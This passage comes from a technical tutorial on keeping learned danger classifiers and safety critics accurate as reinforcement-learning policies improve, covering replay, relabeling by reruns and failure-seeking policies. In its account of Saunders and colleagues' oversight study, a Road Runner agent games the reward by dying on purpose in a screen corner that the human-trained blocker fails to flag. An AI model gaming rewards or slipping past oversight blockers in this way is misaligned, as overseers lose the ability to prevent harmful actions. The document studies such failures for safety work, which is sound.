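The tasks in that experiment had equal training time. Isele and Cosgun then gave the car 2,000 steps of right turns followed by 25,000 steps at a six-lane crossing. The car retained the right turns better with a buffer that spread its examples evenly over the state space than with the reservoir. They suggest this method for cases where brief experiences matter out of proportion to their number, and the robot's blind crossing is such a case. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between states, and it did worse than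 usual on a digit-recognition test, probably because it lacked such a measure. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes a compromise by de Bruin and colleagues, who kept one buffer close to the current policy and spread another almost evenly over states and actions.

Prioritized replay draws some stored examples more often than others. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) gives the usual rule, in which example *i* has priority *p*<sub>i</sub> and is drawn with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>. For a classifier, the natural priority is the size of its error, |*y* − *F*(*s*)|. That is risky when some labels are out of date. Suppose a classifier has learned the late probabilities exactly, and the engineer then replays both sets of 100,000 warehouse steps with this priority. The early failures at the ramp edge are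 2% of the examples but would receive 78% of the draws, because their labels differ most from the current scores. Training on them would push the edge's score back up.

Isele and Cosgun saw a related problem when they used the size of the error to decide what to *store*. This did not prevent forgetting in the driving tasks, and they suspect that it kept the examples the network had never learned. It did relatively well on the digits, which is a classification task like danger prediction, but digit labels, unlike danger labels, don't change as training goes on.

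The agent and the classifier should not share a replay buffer or a sampling rule, because the agent can learn faster when replay favors recent steps. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) made the chance of replaying a step fall smoothly with its age, without excluding old steps. In simulations that collect data from many environments in parallel, and so reuse each step only a few times, agents learned up to 1.35 times as fast as with uniform replay. Prioritized replay was about as good as uniform replay there and took more computing time. When the algorithm reused each step many times, favoring recent steps made almost no difference. At the setting they used throughout, the older half of a full buffer supplies only about 3% of the draws, which is too little for a classifier that has to remember the crossing.

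### Choosing the size of the buffers

The danger buffer can often hold every failure. A state of 100 numbers takes 400 bytes at 32-bit precision, so the 50,000 dangerous states from a million early warehouse steps fit in 20 megabytes. Camera images need far more space. If space runs out, thinning the common failures is better than dropping the oldest. For example, the ramp edge and the crossing could each have a quota. The engineer should record how many examples each quota removes, so that the remaining ones can be weighted to restore the natural proportions.

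A separate danger buffer keeps old failures for a long time, even if it is first-in, first-out (FIFO). Late in training, the robot produces 50 dangerous steps in every 100,000, so a buffer that holds 5,000 dangerous steps takes 10 million steps to turn over. It turns over fastest early in training, when the robot fails most.

The number of separate failures matters more than the number of states. With 32 dangerous examples in each batch, 100,000 updates draw 3.2 million dangerous examples. If the buffer holds the 5,050 dangerous steps from both warehouse stages, the classifier trains on each one about 630 times. If it holds only the 50 late ones, the classifier trains on each one 64,000 times and may memorize the ten collisions they came from. Testing on held-out episodes will show whether this has happened.

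The two buffers should cover the same stretch of training. If the warehouse classifier trained on every failure but only recent safe steps, its data would include 1,030 dangerous steps from the crossing and only the 30 safe ones from the late record. After correcting for the sizes of the two buffers, the classifier would estimate the danger at the crossing as 0.97, when the true danger was 0.50 in both stages. Safe steps are plentiful, so the engineer can thin them at random to save space, as long as each period keeps its share and the correction accounts for the thinning. A small extra buffer of recent steps helps the classifier learn quickly about new places. Isele and Cosgun found that long-term storage alone gave acceptable results, but that combining it with a buffer of recent steps worked better.

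### Replay and the batch ratio in the warehouse

Suppose the engineer pools 100,000 steps from each stage. The pool contains 14,000 steps at the ramp edge, 4,020 of them dangerous, and 2,060 at the crossing, 1,030 of them dangerous. Altogether, 5,050 of the 200,000 steps are dangerous, or 2.5%. The table shows what an ideal classifier would learn from this pool with different shares of dangerous examples in its batches.

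| Dangerous share of each batch | Dangerous examples in a batch of 64 | Score at the edge | Score at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (no balancing) | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 13 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 32 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 51 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The odds correction turns the scores in each of the lower rows back into 0.29 and 0.50. The correction has to use the pool's danger rate of 2.5%. Using the late policy's 0.05% would reduce the crossing's score to 0.019 and repeat the mistake that replay was meant to avoid.

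A larger share of dangerous examples trains the classifier on them more often, but it also compresses the high scores into a narrower range. At 50%, a drop in the score from 0.97 to 0.96 at the crossing lowers the corrected probability from about 0.50 to about 0.41. Lipton and colleagues used 50% and Ju and colleagues used 80%, and neither tested other ratios. Without evidence for a particular value, a sensible start is the smallest share that puts several dangerous examples in every batch, and 20% would be enough here. The engineer should then keep the share fixed or record each change, because the correction depends on it.

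Intrinsic fear subtracts raw balanced scores, which make a poor penalty even when the data is fresh. If the classifier trained in half-dangerous batches, its score at the edge would be 0.93 using only early steps and 0.91 using only late ones. The score hardly changes even though the edge has become 80 times safer, because danger elsewhere has also become rarer and a balanced score measures how a place compares with the average. With *λ* = 0.5, the penalty would still be about 0.45 for each late step at the edge.

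Once the engineer has undone the balancing, replay gives the correct score of 0.50 at the crossing, based on 1,030 dangerous steps instead of 30. At the ramp edge, it gives 0.29, which improves on the frozen classifier's 0.40 but is still 57 times too high. The two kinds of shift explain this difference. If only the visits have changed, old and new examples show the same danger at each place, so pooling them is right. If the policy has learned to handle a place, old and new examples show different levels of danger there, and the classifier learns their average, weighted by the number of visits. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (2025) makes a similar point about agents, that experience from earlier, worse policies acts as erroneous data and biases their value estimates, and it proposes blocking some of that experience from replay. Blocking by age alone would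 correct the score at the ramp edge, but it would also discard most of what the classifier has learned about the crossing.

New data will eventually outweigh the old, but slowly. The pool needs 780,000 late steps at the edge to bring the edge's score down to 0.01, which is still twice the true danger, and the robot would have to take 19.5 million steps to supply them. It may take longer, because the penalty, which is still 0.14 for each step at the edge when *λ* = 0.5, discourages the visits that would lower the score.

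Replay makes no difference to a blocker with the earlier alarm threshold of 0.01. The scores at the edge and the crossing are both above that threshold, so the classifier raises the same 8,020 false alarms in 200,000 late steps as the frozen one did. Replay doesn't help with the wet shortcut either, because it can't supply failures that the robot never recorded. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same gap in a safety critic, which rarely learns what riskier actions would lead to when its buffer contains only a cautious policy's actions.

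## Relabeling stored examples

After replay, the warehouse classifier scored the ramp edge at 0.29, because thousands of stored steps there are still labeled dangerous even though the current robot would brake in time. Relabeling keeps the stored states and changes their labels. The term covers three operations. An engineer can correct labels that were wrong from the start, rerun stored states under the current policy to get new outcomes, or recompute a safety critic's training targets using the actions the current policy would choose. Correcting labels takes human time, and rerunning states takes simulator steps. Recomputing targets needs neither, but the new targets are only as good as the critic that supplies them.

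### Correcting labels that were wrong from the start

A label is wrong if it contradicts what happened. A human labeler may have overlooked a catastrophe, or a logging fault may have shifted the recorded time of a collision by a few steps. The usual procedure is to train the classifier on the existing labels, list the examples where its score disagrees most with the label, check those against the recording, fix the mistakes and retrain. This requires a recording detailed enough to check each label, but no simulator.

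In an early example, Saunders and colleagues had a human oversee game-playing agents for the first 4.5 hours of training. They slowed the game down so that the human could watch every frame and block any action about to cause a catastrophe. When the human blocked an action, the game received a safe one instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers stored each state and proposed action, labeled by whether the human had blocked it. They trained an image classifier, the blocker, to imitate these decisions, and set its threshold to try to catch every catastrophe, accepting some false alarms. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

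The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well.

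The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. This makes sense because each label records whether the next move takes the paddle into the zone. That depends on the paddle's position and the move, and hardly at all on what the agent does afterwards, so a correct label stays correct for any policy.

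The blocker was still needed after the agent had mastered Pong, because the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions. The test with learning switched off, described in the first section, showed that these attempts came from forgetting rather than random action choice. The probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action also kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

The blocker did less well in Road Runner. An agent can earn more points in this game by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of struggling with the second. The blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.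 Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker missed the danger because this position looked too different from the others.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes finding and correcting labeling mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without oversight. Twenty minutes allows only 0.06 seconds per frame, so they can't have studied every frame. Their appendix describes reviewing episodes and looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with the label.

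A twentyfold improvement for 20 minutes of work is a good reason to check labels before trying anything more elaborate. The cause of the improvement is less clear. There was no control run with a blocker retrained on the uncorrected labels, so some of the difference could come from chance in the second training run. Correcting labels also can't add missing images, so if the 20,000 frames contained no deaths in the top corner, the cleaner labels must have helped the blocker generalize from deaths elsewhere.

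In the warehouse, a stored label can be correct even when the classifier disagrees with it. At the blind crossing, half the steps are dangerous and half are safe, so even a perfect classifier would score each one 0.50 and disagree with every label, though most of those labels are right. At the ramp edge, an old danger label accurately records a failure of the early robot. A reviewer who changed it to "safe" because the new robot brakes would be guessing at an outcome that a simulator could determine.

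### What human labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human has to spend on the original labels as

*C* = *t*<sub>human</sub> × *ρ* × *N*<sub>cat</sub>,

where *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, they measured 0.8 seconds per observation and had 120 labeled catastrophes. The table applies the same two numbers to the warehouse, where *ρ* is one divided by the danger rate.

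| Agent | Observations per dangerous one (*ρ*) | Observations to label | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained | 166 | 19,920 | About 4 hours |
| Pong, already avoiding the zone | 100,000 | 12 million | About 110 days |
| Warehouse, early policy | 20 | 2,400 | 32 minutes |
| Warehouse, late policy | 2,000 | 240,000 | 53 hours |

The 110 days are 24 hours each, so one person working eight hours a day would need 333 days. The classifier's task is the same in both Pong rows, which differ only in how often the agent attempts something the human must block. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns faster can increase the human time needed for labeling, because its catastrophes become rare sooner.

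The warehouse robot's sensors label collisions automatically, so the formula matters there only if a person has to judge something the sensors don't detect, such as a near miss with a worker. In that case, human labels are easiest to collect early in training. The estimate of 120 examples is specific to a very simple catastrophe. With a warning horizon of 5 steps, 120 dangerous steps could come from 24 collisions.

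Changing where episodes start can reduce *ρ*. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the left-hand barrier, where it received no penalties, so it rarely moved under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to move there would have taken 70 hours of labeling. They avoided this by starting the agent in the center in some episodes and on the right in others.

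### Rerunning stored states

To rerun a stored state, the engineer puts the current policy into the situation that an earlier policy reached and watches what happens.

1. While collecting data, save a snapshot of the simulator with each state that may be worth rerunning.
2. At a later checkpoint, draw stored states from each place, including states with safe labels.
3. Load each snapshot and run the current policy for *k* steps or until it fails, with the usual exploration noise and with any blocker only observing.
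4. Store the new label together with the checkpoint that produced it, and train the classifier on the newest label.

Each restart takes at most *k* steps, so the number of steps is easy to budget. Returning to a state in the middle of an episode is harder. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary reinforcement-learning environments rarely allow this, and that Gym, a widely used programming interface for them, resets only to an initial state. Text is an exception, because feeding a language model the first part of an answer restores the state completely.

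A snapshot must contain more than the classifier's inputs. *SimPT* (2026), a framework for training robot policies on corrected failures, saves the simulator's state, the active stages of the task and the time of the snapshot. After a failed run, it loads the snapshot from the most advanced stage and lets a programmed expert try to finish the task. If the expert fails, *SimPT* tries again from an earlier stage. If a policy has a memory, the snapshot must also include it, since a policy that reads its last 20 observations will act differently when 19 of them are missing.

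Repeated restarts can take too long when the environment is slow to rebuild. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) wanted to know the effect of every command that language-model agents had issued while repairing a computer network, 31,480 turns in all. They judged repeated reruns impractical at that scale, so they built a symbolic model of the network and used it to calculate how many repairs each state still needed. These labels don't depend on the agent, so they can't go stale. But few environments are simple enough to model this way. Even with a network of six computers around one router, they had to discard 9% of the turns because the model didn't match the emulated network.

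Rerunning stored states on a physical robot is usually impossible, because an engineer can't recreate a state such as the middle of a fall. The engineer can rerun the states in a simulator, but the labels then describe the danger in the simulator rather than on the robot.

### The warehouse after 12,000 restarts

The early record of 100,000 steps contains 10,000 states at the ramp edge and 2,000 at the blind crossing. Suppose the engineer saved snapshots of all 12,000 and runs the late policy once from each. With a horizon of 5 steps, this takes at most 60,000 steps.

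About 50 of the 10,000 restarts at the edge end in failure, as do about 1,000 of the 2,000 at the crossing. A classifier trained on the new labels learns failure probabilities of 0.005 and 0.50, which are the true values. If the restarts were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.004 to 0.007 at the edge and 0.48 to 0.52 at the crossing. The real intervals are wider because many stored states are consecutive steps of the same visit.

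The next table compares relabeling with the earlier responses over 200,000 late steps. The alarm threshold is still 0.01, and the penalties are still 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a missed dangerous step.

| Response | Score at the edge | Score at the crossing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 0.40 | 0.50 | 8,020 |
| Odds correction | 0.0063 | 0.0094 | 9,900 |
| Replay with old labels | 0.29 | 0.50 | 8,020 |
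| Rerunning | 0.005 | 0.50 | 4,020 |

Rerunning works here because it starts from states the old policy visited and records what happens under the new policy. The late robot would need 3.3 million ordinary steps to reach the crossing 2,000 times, about 56 times as many as the restarts take. The engineer can also add the late robot's own record to the training data without changing either score, since both sets of labels now describe the same policy.

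The engineer may not need all 12,000 restarts. She could first try 200 states from each place. The old labels predict about 80 dangerous outcomes at the edge and 100 at the crossing. The late policy would produce about 1 at the edge and 100 at the crossing, so only the edge would need a full rerun. This test takes at most 2,000 steps. For a fixed number of restarts, running many different states once is usually better than running a few states many times, because the classifier averages over similar states.

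Rerunning only the old failures gives wrong danger estimates. Suppose the simulator draws the forklift's next moves afresh at each restart. Of the 1,000 crossing states with danger labels, about 500 end in a collision this time. If the other 1,000 keep their old safe labels, the classifier learns a collision rate of 500 out of 2,000, or 0.25, even though the true rate is still 0.5. Rerunning the old safe states would have produced about 500 more collisions. Places that used to be safe can also become dangerous, and Xu and colleagues' reruns, described earlier, found many such new failures. A small sample of restarts is therefore worth running even on open floor, in case the late robot has started to drive faster there.

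Rerunning does little for the wet shortcut. The early robot hardly ever went there, so there are few stored states to restart from.

### Whose safety does a label describe?

The warehouse labels came from restarting the current policy, but the engineer can run any policy from the restarted state. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy other than the current one. Its four-legged robot normally runs a compliant policy, which tracks a commanded speed and yields by an adjustable amount when something pushes or pulls the robot. A separate recovery policy only restores balance, and a model called a safety critic determines when to switch to it.

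1. Run the compliant policy in simulation with random commands and random pushes.
2. Whenever the robot falls, store the 150 steps before the fall, which is three seconds at 50 steps per second.
3. Train the recovery policy, using the stored states as starting points.
4. Restart the simulator from each stored state, run the recovery policy, and label the state 1 if it saves the robot and 0 if it doesn't.
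5. Train the critic to predict this label from measurements that the real robot can make.

Step 4 requires information that step 5 leaves out. Zhang and colleagues store the robot's height, orientation, velocity and the force acting on it, because the robot's sensors do not measure enough to set up the simulator. The critic learns from recorded outcomes rather than its own later estimates, so it is closer to a danger classifier than to most safety critics.

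Every stored state preceded a fall, so labels based on the original outcome would have marked them all as dangerous. The new label describes how safe the recovery policy is in states that the compliant policy reached. A high score means that a handover would still work, even if the robot would certainly fall with the compliant policy in control. This makes the score suitable for deciding when to switch policies, and Zhang and colleagues hand over when it drops below 0.9. It would be a poor penalty for the compliant policy, which could repeatedly lead the robot toward a fall without being penalized, as long as a rescue remained possible.

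The choice also determines when the labels go stale. Training the recovery policy further would make them out of date. They would stay correct if only the compliant policy were trained further, although this would change which states the critic has to score. Zhang and colleagues finished both policies before they trained the critic, so their experiments don't test staleness.

Under pushes of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot stayed up 90.8% of the time with the learned critic and 68.4% with a simple rule that hands over when the body tips too fast. Under weaker pushes the rates were almost equal (99.7% and 99.4%). Success under strong pushes fell to 85.2% when the recovery policy's training did not start from stored states. None of these comparisons replaces the new labels with the original ones, so they show that the whole arrangement works but not how much relabeling contributes. The training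 set also contains no ordinary walking, although the critic has to score every moment of it. This seems to have done little harm, since changing the handover threshold made little difference when the pushes were weaker than 200 newtons.

The table lists the main kinds of label by whose safety they describe.

| Source of the label | Whose safety it describes | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| A human judging whether one action is about to cause a catastrophe | Any policy's, if the outcome follows at once | When the definition of a catastrophe changes |
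| The recorded outcome | The policy that was running, with any blocker that was acting | When that policy changes |
| A rerun under the current policy | The current policy's | As training continues |
| A rerun under a recovery policy | The recovery policy's | When the recovery policy changes |
| The outcome of a fixed maneuver | The maneuver's | When the maneuver changes |

Ju and colleagues keep the recorded outcomes in their buffer of unsafe examples and never rerun the examples. The labels therefore describe a mixture of all the policies since training began, each combined with the safety filter in use at the time.

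Stored labels stay correct if the agent can only choose among fixed maneuvers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among four maneuvers in a simulated town, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. A critic estimates the probability that a maneuver will finish without a violation. Training changes which maneuvers the agent picks but not how it carries them out, so the correct score for each maneuver never changes, and data from any stage of training remain valid. Only covariate shift remains. However, the agent can't learn to brake better within a maneuver, and the score doesn't account for what happens after the maneuver ends, even if the agent is left in a bad position.

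Whether a label should depend on the policy depends on what the label is for. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) studies models that grade the steps of a written solution, with labels based on how often a language model reaches the right answer from each step. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets a bad one if the model later makes a mistake. The paper treats both as noise, which is reasonable because a step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues the solution. A danger penalty is supposed to reflect what the robot will do next, so it is useful for its labels to depend on the policy, provided they come from the robot's current policy.

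### Recomputing a safety critic's targets

A safety critic's target for a stored step contains the critic's own estimate for the next state and next action, so an engineer can update old data without running the agent. For each stored step, the algorithm loads the next state *s′*, gets an action *a′* for that state from the current policy, and uses the critic's estimate *Q*<sub>safe</sub>(*s′*, *a′*) in the target instead of an estimate for the recorded action. Thananjeyan and colleagues do this in every update and take the estimate from a separate copy of the critic, a common way to keep the targets stable. The method requires one or a few extra evaluations of two networks.

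Suppose a stored step brings the warehouse robot to the ramp edge, where it can brake or roll on. The critic estimates the risk at 0.005 for braking and 0.795 for rolling on. The early policy braked half the time, so the target was the average, 0.40 (ignoring the discount). The late policy always brakes, so recomputing the target for the same stored step gives 0.005, without running the robot again.

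This works only if the critic was trained on enough examples of braking, which the early robot provided. If the robot had never braked, the critic would have to extrapolate, and an estimate of 0.10 would make the target 20 times too high. Recomputing the target can't reveal this error because it uses no new outcomes. The critic in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* has the same weakness with bold actions because it was trained on cautious ones. Underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, because training steers the policy toward actions that wrongly look safe.

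Some evidence suggests that such learned estimates can be much worse than reruns. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied value networks in mathematical reasoning. A value network predicts future reward, much as a safety critic predicts future failure. They compared the network's estimates with the average result of several fresh continuations from the same point. The network was biased and barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Replacing it with reruns gave better results in less total time, although each training iteration was generally slower. Mathematical reasoning differs greatly from robot safety, but the experiment compares the two methods directly.

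Srinivasan and colleagues avoid the pessimism that old data cause in a different way. Their loss, as written, uses the next action the agent actually took, so it involves no relabeling. At each iteration, they collect new episodes with the critic's own constraint switched on and train the critic on those instead of the old data. Collecting these episodes requires additional environment steps.

A danger classifier with a fixed horizon has no such target to recompute, because its label records the outcome of *k* steps that the old policy chose. An engineer who wants this option can train a chain of models, one for each horizon from 1 to *k*. The target for horizon *k* is 1 if the next state is a failure, and otherwise it is the average of

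*F*<sub>k−1</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)

over the current policy's actions *a′*, with *F*<sub>0</sub> = 0. The model for horizon 1 learns only from recorded outcomes, so errors can pass through at most *k* − 1 estimates. The price is *k* models instead of one, and each still needs examples of the actions that the current policy takes.

When a filter or recovery policy changes an action, the record has to store the proposed and executed actions separately. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the policy together with its filter. If the engineer stores the proposed action instead, the data pair it with the result of a different action. Each time the robot proposes to drive into a shelf and the filter brakes, the critic receives an example in which driving into a shelf ended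 well. A critic that has to judge proposals therefore needs the executed actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately store proposed actions for their task policy, however, so that it learns what its proposals lead to once the recovery policy has intervened.

### When stored states no longer matter

A rerun gives a correct label for a state even if the current policy would never get there. The robot from section two always approaches the ramp edge slowly but still can't stop from high speed. Half of the stored edge states are fast approaches, so restarting from every stored edge state gives an average danger of 0.40 again. A classifier that doesn't receive the speed will learn 0.40 for the edge even after 10,000 correct reruns, although the danger on the robot's own visits is 0.005.

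If reruns disagree this much with the ordinary visits in the robot's record, the stored states differ from the recent ones in some way that the classifier's inputs don't capture. The best remedy is to add the missing input. Otherwise, the engineer can reduce the stored states' weights, making each proportional to how often the current policy reaches similar states.

To test whether the policy can still reach a stored state, the engineer can load a snapshot from 20 steps earlier in the same episode, run the current policy repeatedly and count how often it comes close to that state. If it never does in 300 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance per attempt. This tests only the old episode's route, and the policy may be able to reach the state by another.

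A state that the policy avoids may still be relevant, because the penalty may be keeping the policy away. If the engineer deletes the crossing from the data, the robot may return to it. *Self-ReSET* keeps its stored failures relevant by adding new unsafe openings as the language model produces them, so the buffer follows the model's changing mistakes.

Deleting old examples is safer than relabeling them when the environment has changed. If the warehouse adds a guard rail along the ramp, rerunning the old snapshots in the old simulator would produce precise labels for the ramp as it was before the rail. The engineer should update the simulator first, then rerun the snapshots that still make sense in it and discard the rest.

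## Producing new failures on purpose

Replay and relabeling can only use states that some earlier policy reached, so neither could correct the classifier's score for the wet shortcut. An engineer who needs examples from states no earlier policy reached has to create them. She can train a second policy to look for failures, start the current policy in harder situations, make the environment hostile or pay people to invent examples. It is difficult to make these new failures match the danger that the current policy faces.

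### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that safe training can undermine itself, which they call the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the estimate of which states are safe gets worse, and the worse estimate then makes the policy less safe.

They call a state feasible under a policy if the policy can never reach a violation from it. To measure how far a state is from being feasible, they use the constraint decay function,

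*G*(*s*) = E[*γ*<sup>*N*</sup>],

where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation and *γ* is a discount below 1. With their discount of 0.97, a certain violation gives 0.74 if it is 10 steps away and 0.05 if it is 100 steps away. A feasible state gives 0. The function obeys the same equation as the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, so a network can learn it partly from its own later estimates. For the theory, Yang and colleagues assume something simpler: the engineer runs the policy *K* times from state *s*, each time until it violates a constraint, and averages *γ*<sup>*N*</sup> to get an estimate *Ĝ*(*s*).

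Their first theorem limits the error of that estimate. If *N* has a finite mean *μ* and a finite standard deviation *σ*, then

E[|*Ĝ*(*s*) − *G*(*s*)| / *G*(*s*)] ≤ |ln *γ*| *σ* / √*K* + (ln *γ*)² *σ*² / *γ*<sup>*μ*</sup>.

In words, the upper limit on the average relative error rises when violations take longer to arrive and when their timing is more variable.

The second theorem compares two policies, *π* and *π′*. Policy *π′* counts as safer in a state if its next step is no more likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. If *π′* is safer in this sense throughout a certain set of states, then in each of those states

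*σ*²(*π′*) ≥ *σ*²(*π*).

The set contains only states that are far from a violation and infeasible under both policies, and from which each policy has at least an even chance of moving closer to a violation at the next step. The theorem also requires that the distance to a violation changes by a limited amount per step, and that the time spent on the first stretch is only weakly correlated with the time spent on the rest. Together, the two theorems imply that a safer policy has a higher limit on its estimation error.

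### A random walk toward a violation

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves one step at a time, toward the violation with probability *p* and away from it with probability 1 − *p*. If the violation is *L* steps away, the average time to reach it is *L* / (2*p* − 1), and the variance is

*σ*² = *L* × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / (2*p* − 1)³.

(The paper has *L*² in place of *L*, which would be right only if all *L* stages of a run took the same time. The variance rises as *p* falls toward one half in either case.)

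This example is simple enough to compare the limit with the actual error. The table shows both for 100 runs that start 10 steps from the violation, with a discount of 0.97.

| *p* | Average steps to violation | Standard deviation | Limit on relative error | Actual relative error | Actual absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
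| 0.51 | 500 | 1,118 | 4.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.013 |

The relative error grows as the agent gets safer, but the limit grows so much faster that it is soon no use to an engineer. The absolute error, which is what distorts a danger penalty, even falls slightly between the last two rows.

### How far the argument goes

The theorems give only an upper bound on the error, which can stay small even when the bound rises, so they do not prove that estimates must get worse as a policy gets safer. The bound is also loose, because its second term doesn't shrink as *K* grows, even though the average of more independent runs approaches the true value.

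The conditions exclude many of the states that matter in practice. The mean of *N* is finite only if the agent is certain to violate a constraint eventually. At the blind crossing, the warehouse robot gets through safely about half the time and may then complete its delivery, so the first theorem doesn't apply there. The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. It treats the policy as being made safer one state at a time and assumes that each change leaves the variance in all other states unchanged, but runs from those states may pass through the altered one.

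There is a simpler argument for a similar conclusion. Yang and colleagues hold *K* constant, so the safer policy gets as many complete runs to violation as the reckless one, but in practice an engineer has a fixed number of steps. In the random walk, 5,000 steps are enough for about 400 runs at *p* = 0.9, 100 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.51. The absolute errors are then about 0.002, 0.015 and 0.04, and they keep growing because there are fewer runs. A danger classifier has the same shortage at the crossing, which the late robot hardly ever visits.

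### A second policy that seeks violations

Yang and colleagues respond by training two policies in the same simulator, the first to earn reward within the constraints and the second to violate them while behaving much like the first.

1. The first policy takes a step, and the algorithm stores it.
2. The algorithm updates a running average of how many of the first policy's choices look feasible, meaning that their estimated *G* is at most 0.1. With a discount of 0.97, that corresponds to a certain violation about 76 steps away.
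3. If the average is above 95%, the second policy supplies the next sample. Otherwise, the first policy does. Each policy therefore provides half the data once the trigger fires, and the total number of samples stays the same.
4. Each policy has its own safety critic, and both critics train on the combined data.
5. The second policy learns to maximize its own critic's estimate, subject to a limit on how far the two policies' action probabilities may differ.

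The trigger depends on the critic whose accuracy is in doubt. If the critic greatly overestimates danger, it may never classify more than 95% of choices as feasible. The second policy would then never start, and the overestimates would go uncorrected.

The combined data contain more violations than the first policy would produce, so the algorithm weights each sample from the second policy. The weight for a state reached at step *t* is

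*w* = Π<sub>*i*≤*t*</sub> *π*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *s*<sub>i</sub>) / *π*<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *s*<sub>i</sub>),

the probability of the actions so far under the first policy divided by their probability under the second. This is an approximation, because it considers only one route to the state. It can also make samples worthless. If the first policy is half as likely to take each of 20 actions, the weight is about one in a million. The limit on the difference between the policies is there to prevent this, but the value in the experiments is generous. It allows an average ratio as low as about 1 to 150 at every step.

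The weights undo the enrichment on average, so violations count for about as much as they would in the first policy's own data, but the critic has more distinct violations to learn from. Like the recomputed targets in the previous section, the critic's targets use the action that the first policy would choose next, so they estimate the first policy's risk even when the second policy was acting. A danger classifier trained on recorded outcomes instead learns from labels that depend on whichever policy was acting.

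Staying close to the first policy matters because a safety model can be accurate in some states but not in the ones the agent reaches. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) pairs a goal-seeking policy with a separately trained safety policy. In one failed run on a version of Cart-Pole, the safety policy took control before the mistake, but by then the goal-seeking policy had moved toward states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training.

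Mixing data from two policies can also destabilize training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) shows a critic's loss gradually diverging when a safe controller often overrides the learning policy, and attributes this to sudden jumps between the two kinds of data. A classifier with fixed labels should be less prone to this problem because its errors don't change its training targets.

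### Results in 14 simulated environments

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 14 environments of Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Eight environments involve driving a small robot around hazards, and six involve walking, running or swimming below a speed limit. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all environments during the last tenth of training. Adding the policy made that share about ten times higher in most environments.

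The first policy became safer as well. Its violations kept spiking late in training without the second policy but stayed near zero with the full method. In the PointGoal task, average violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, and reward fell slightly, from 26.5 to 25.8. In PointPush, violations fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the spread between seeds was larger than the drop.

The critics' errors also suggest that the second policy helps. Yang and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with outcomes on 100,000 states in each of four environments. With the second policy, the errors formed a narrow peak around zero, and without it they were much more spread out. This is better evidence for the remedy than for the paradox, because it compares two methods after training rather than tracking whether one critic's error grows as its policy gets safer. It's also unclear from the description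 whether both critics scored the same states, which matters because a policy that avoids danger visits states that are easier to score.

Deliberately producing more violations does not always help. In eight of the environments, lowering the trigger from 95% to 90% reduced average violations, measured relative to a standard algorithm without constraints, from 0.003 to 0.001. Lowering it to 50% raised the average to 0.020, and most of the increase came from a single task. Letting the policies differ twice as much raised the average to 0.060. Reward almost disappeared in that same task, where a simulated car pushes an object. None of these tests removed the weights, so the weights' contribution is unknown.

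All of this depends on a simulator, because the second policy drives into the hazards. Yang and colleagues restrict the method to training where violations do no damage and only the finished policy has to be safe.

### Other ways to get failures

Yang and colleagues note that prioritized replay doesn't help much when there are few violations to replay. Other methods produce new violations, but the labels mean something different for each method.

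| Source | Whose danger the labels describe | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that seeks failures | The seeking policy's, unless the current policy takes over | It repeats the easiest failure |
| Perturbed starting states | The current policy's | The states may never occur |
| An adversarial environment | The current policy's, under hostile conditions | The probabilities are too high for normal use |
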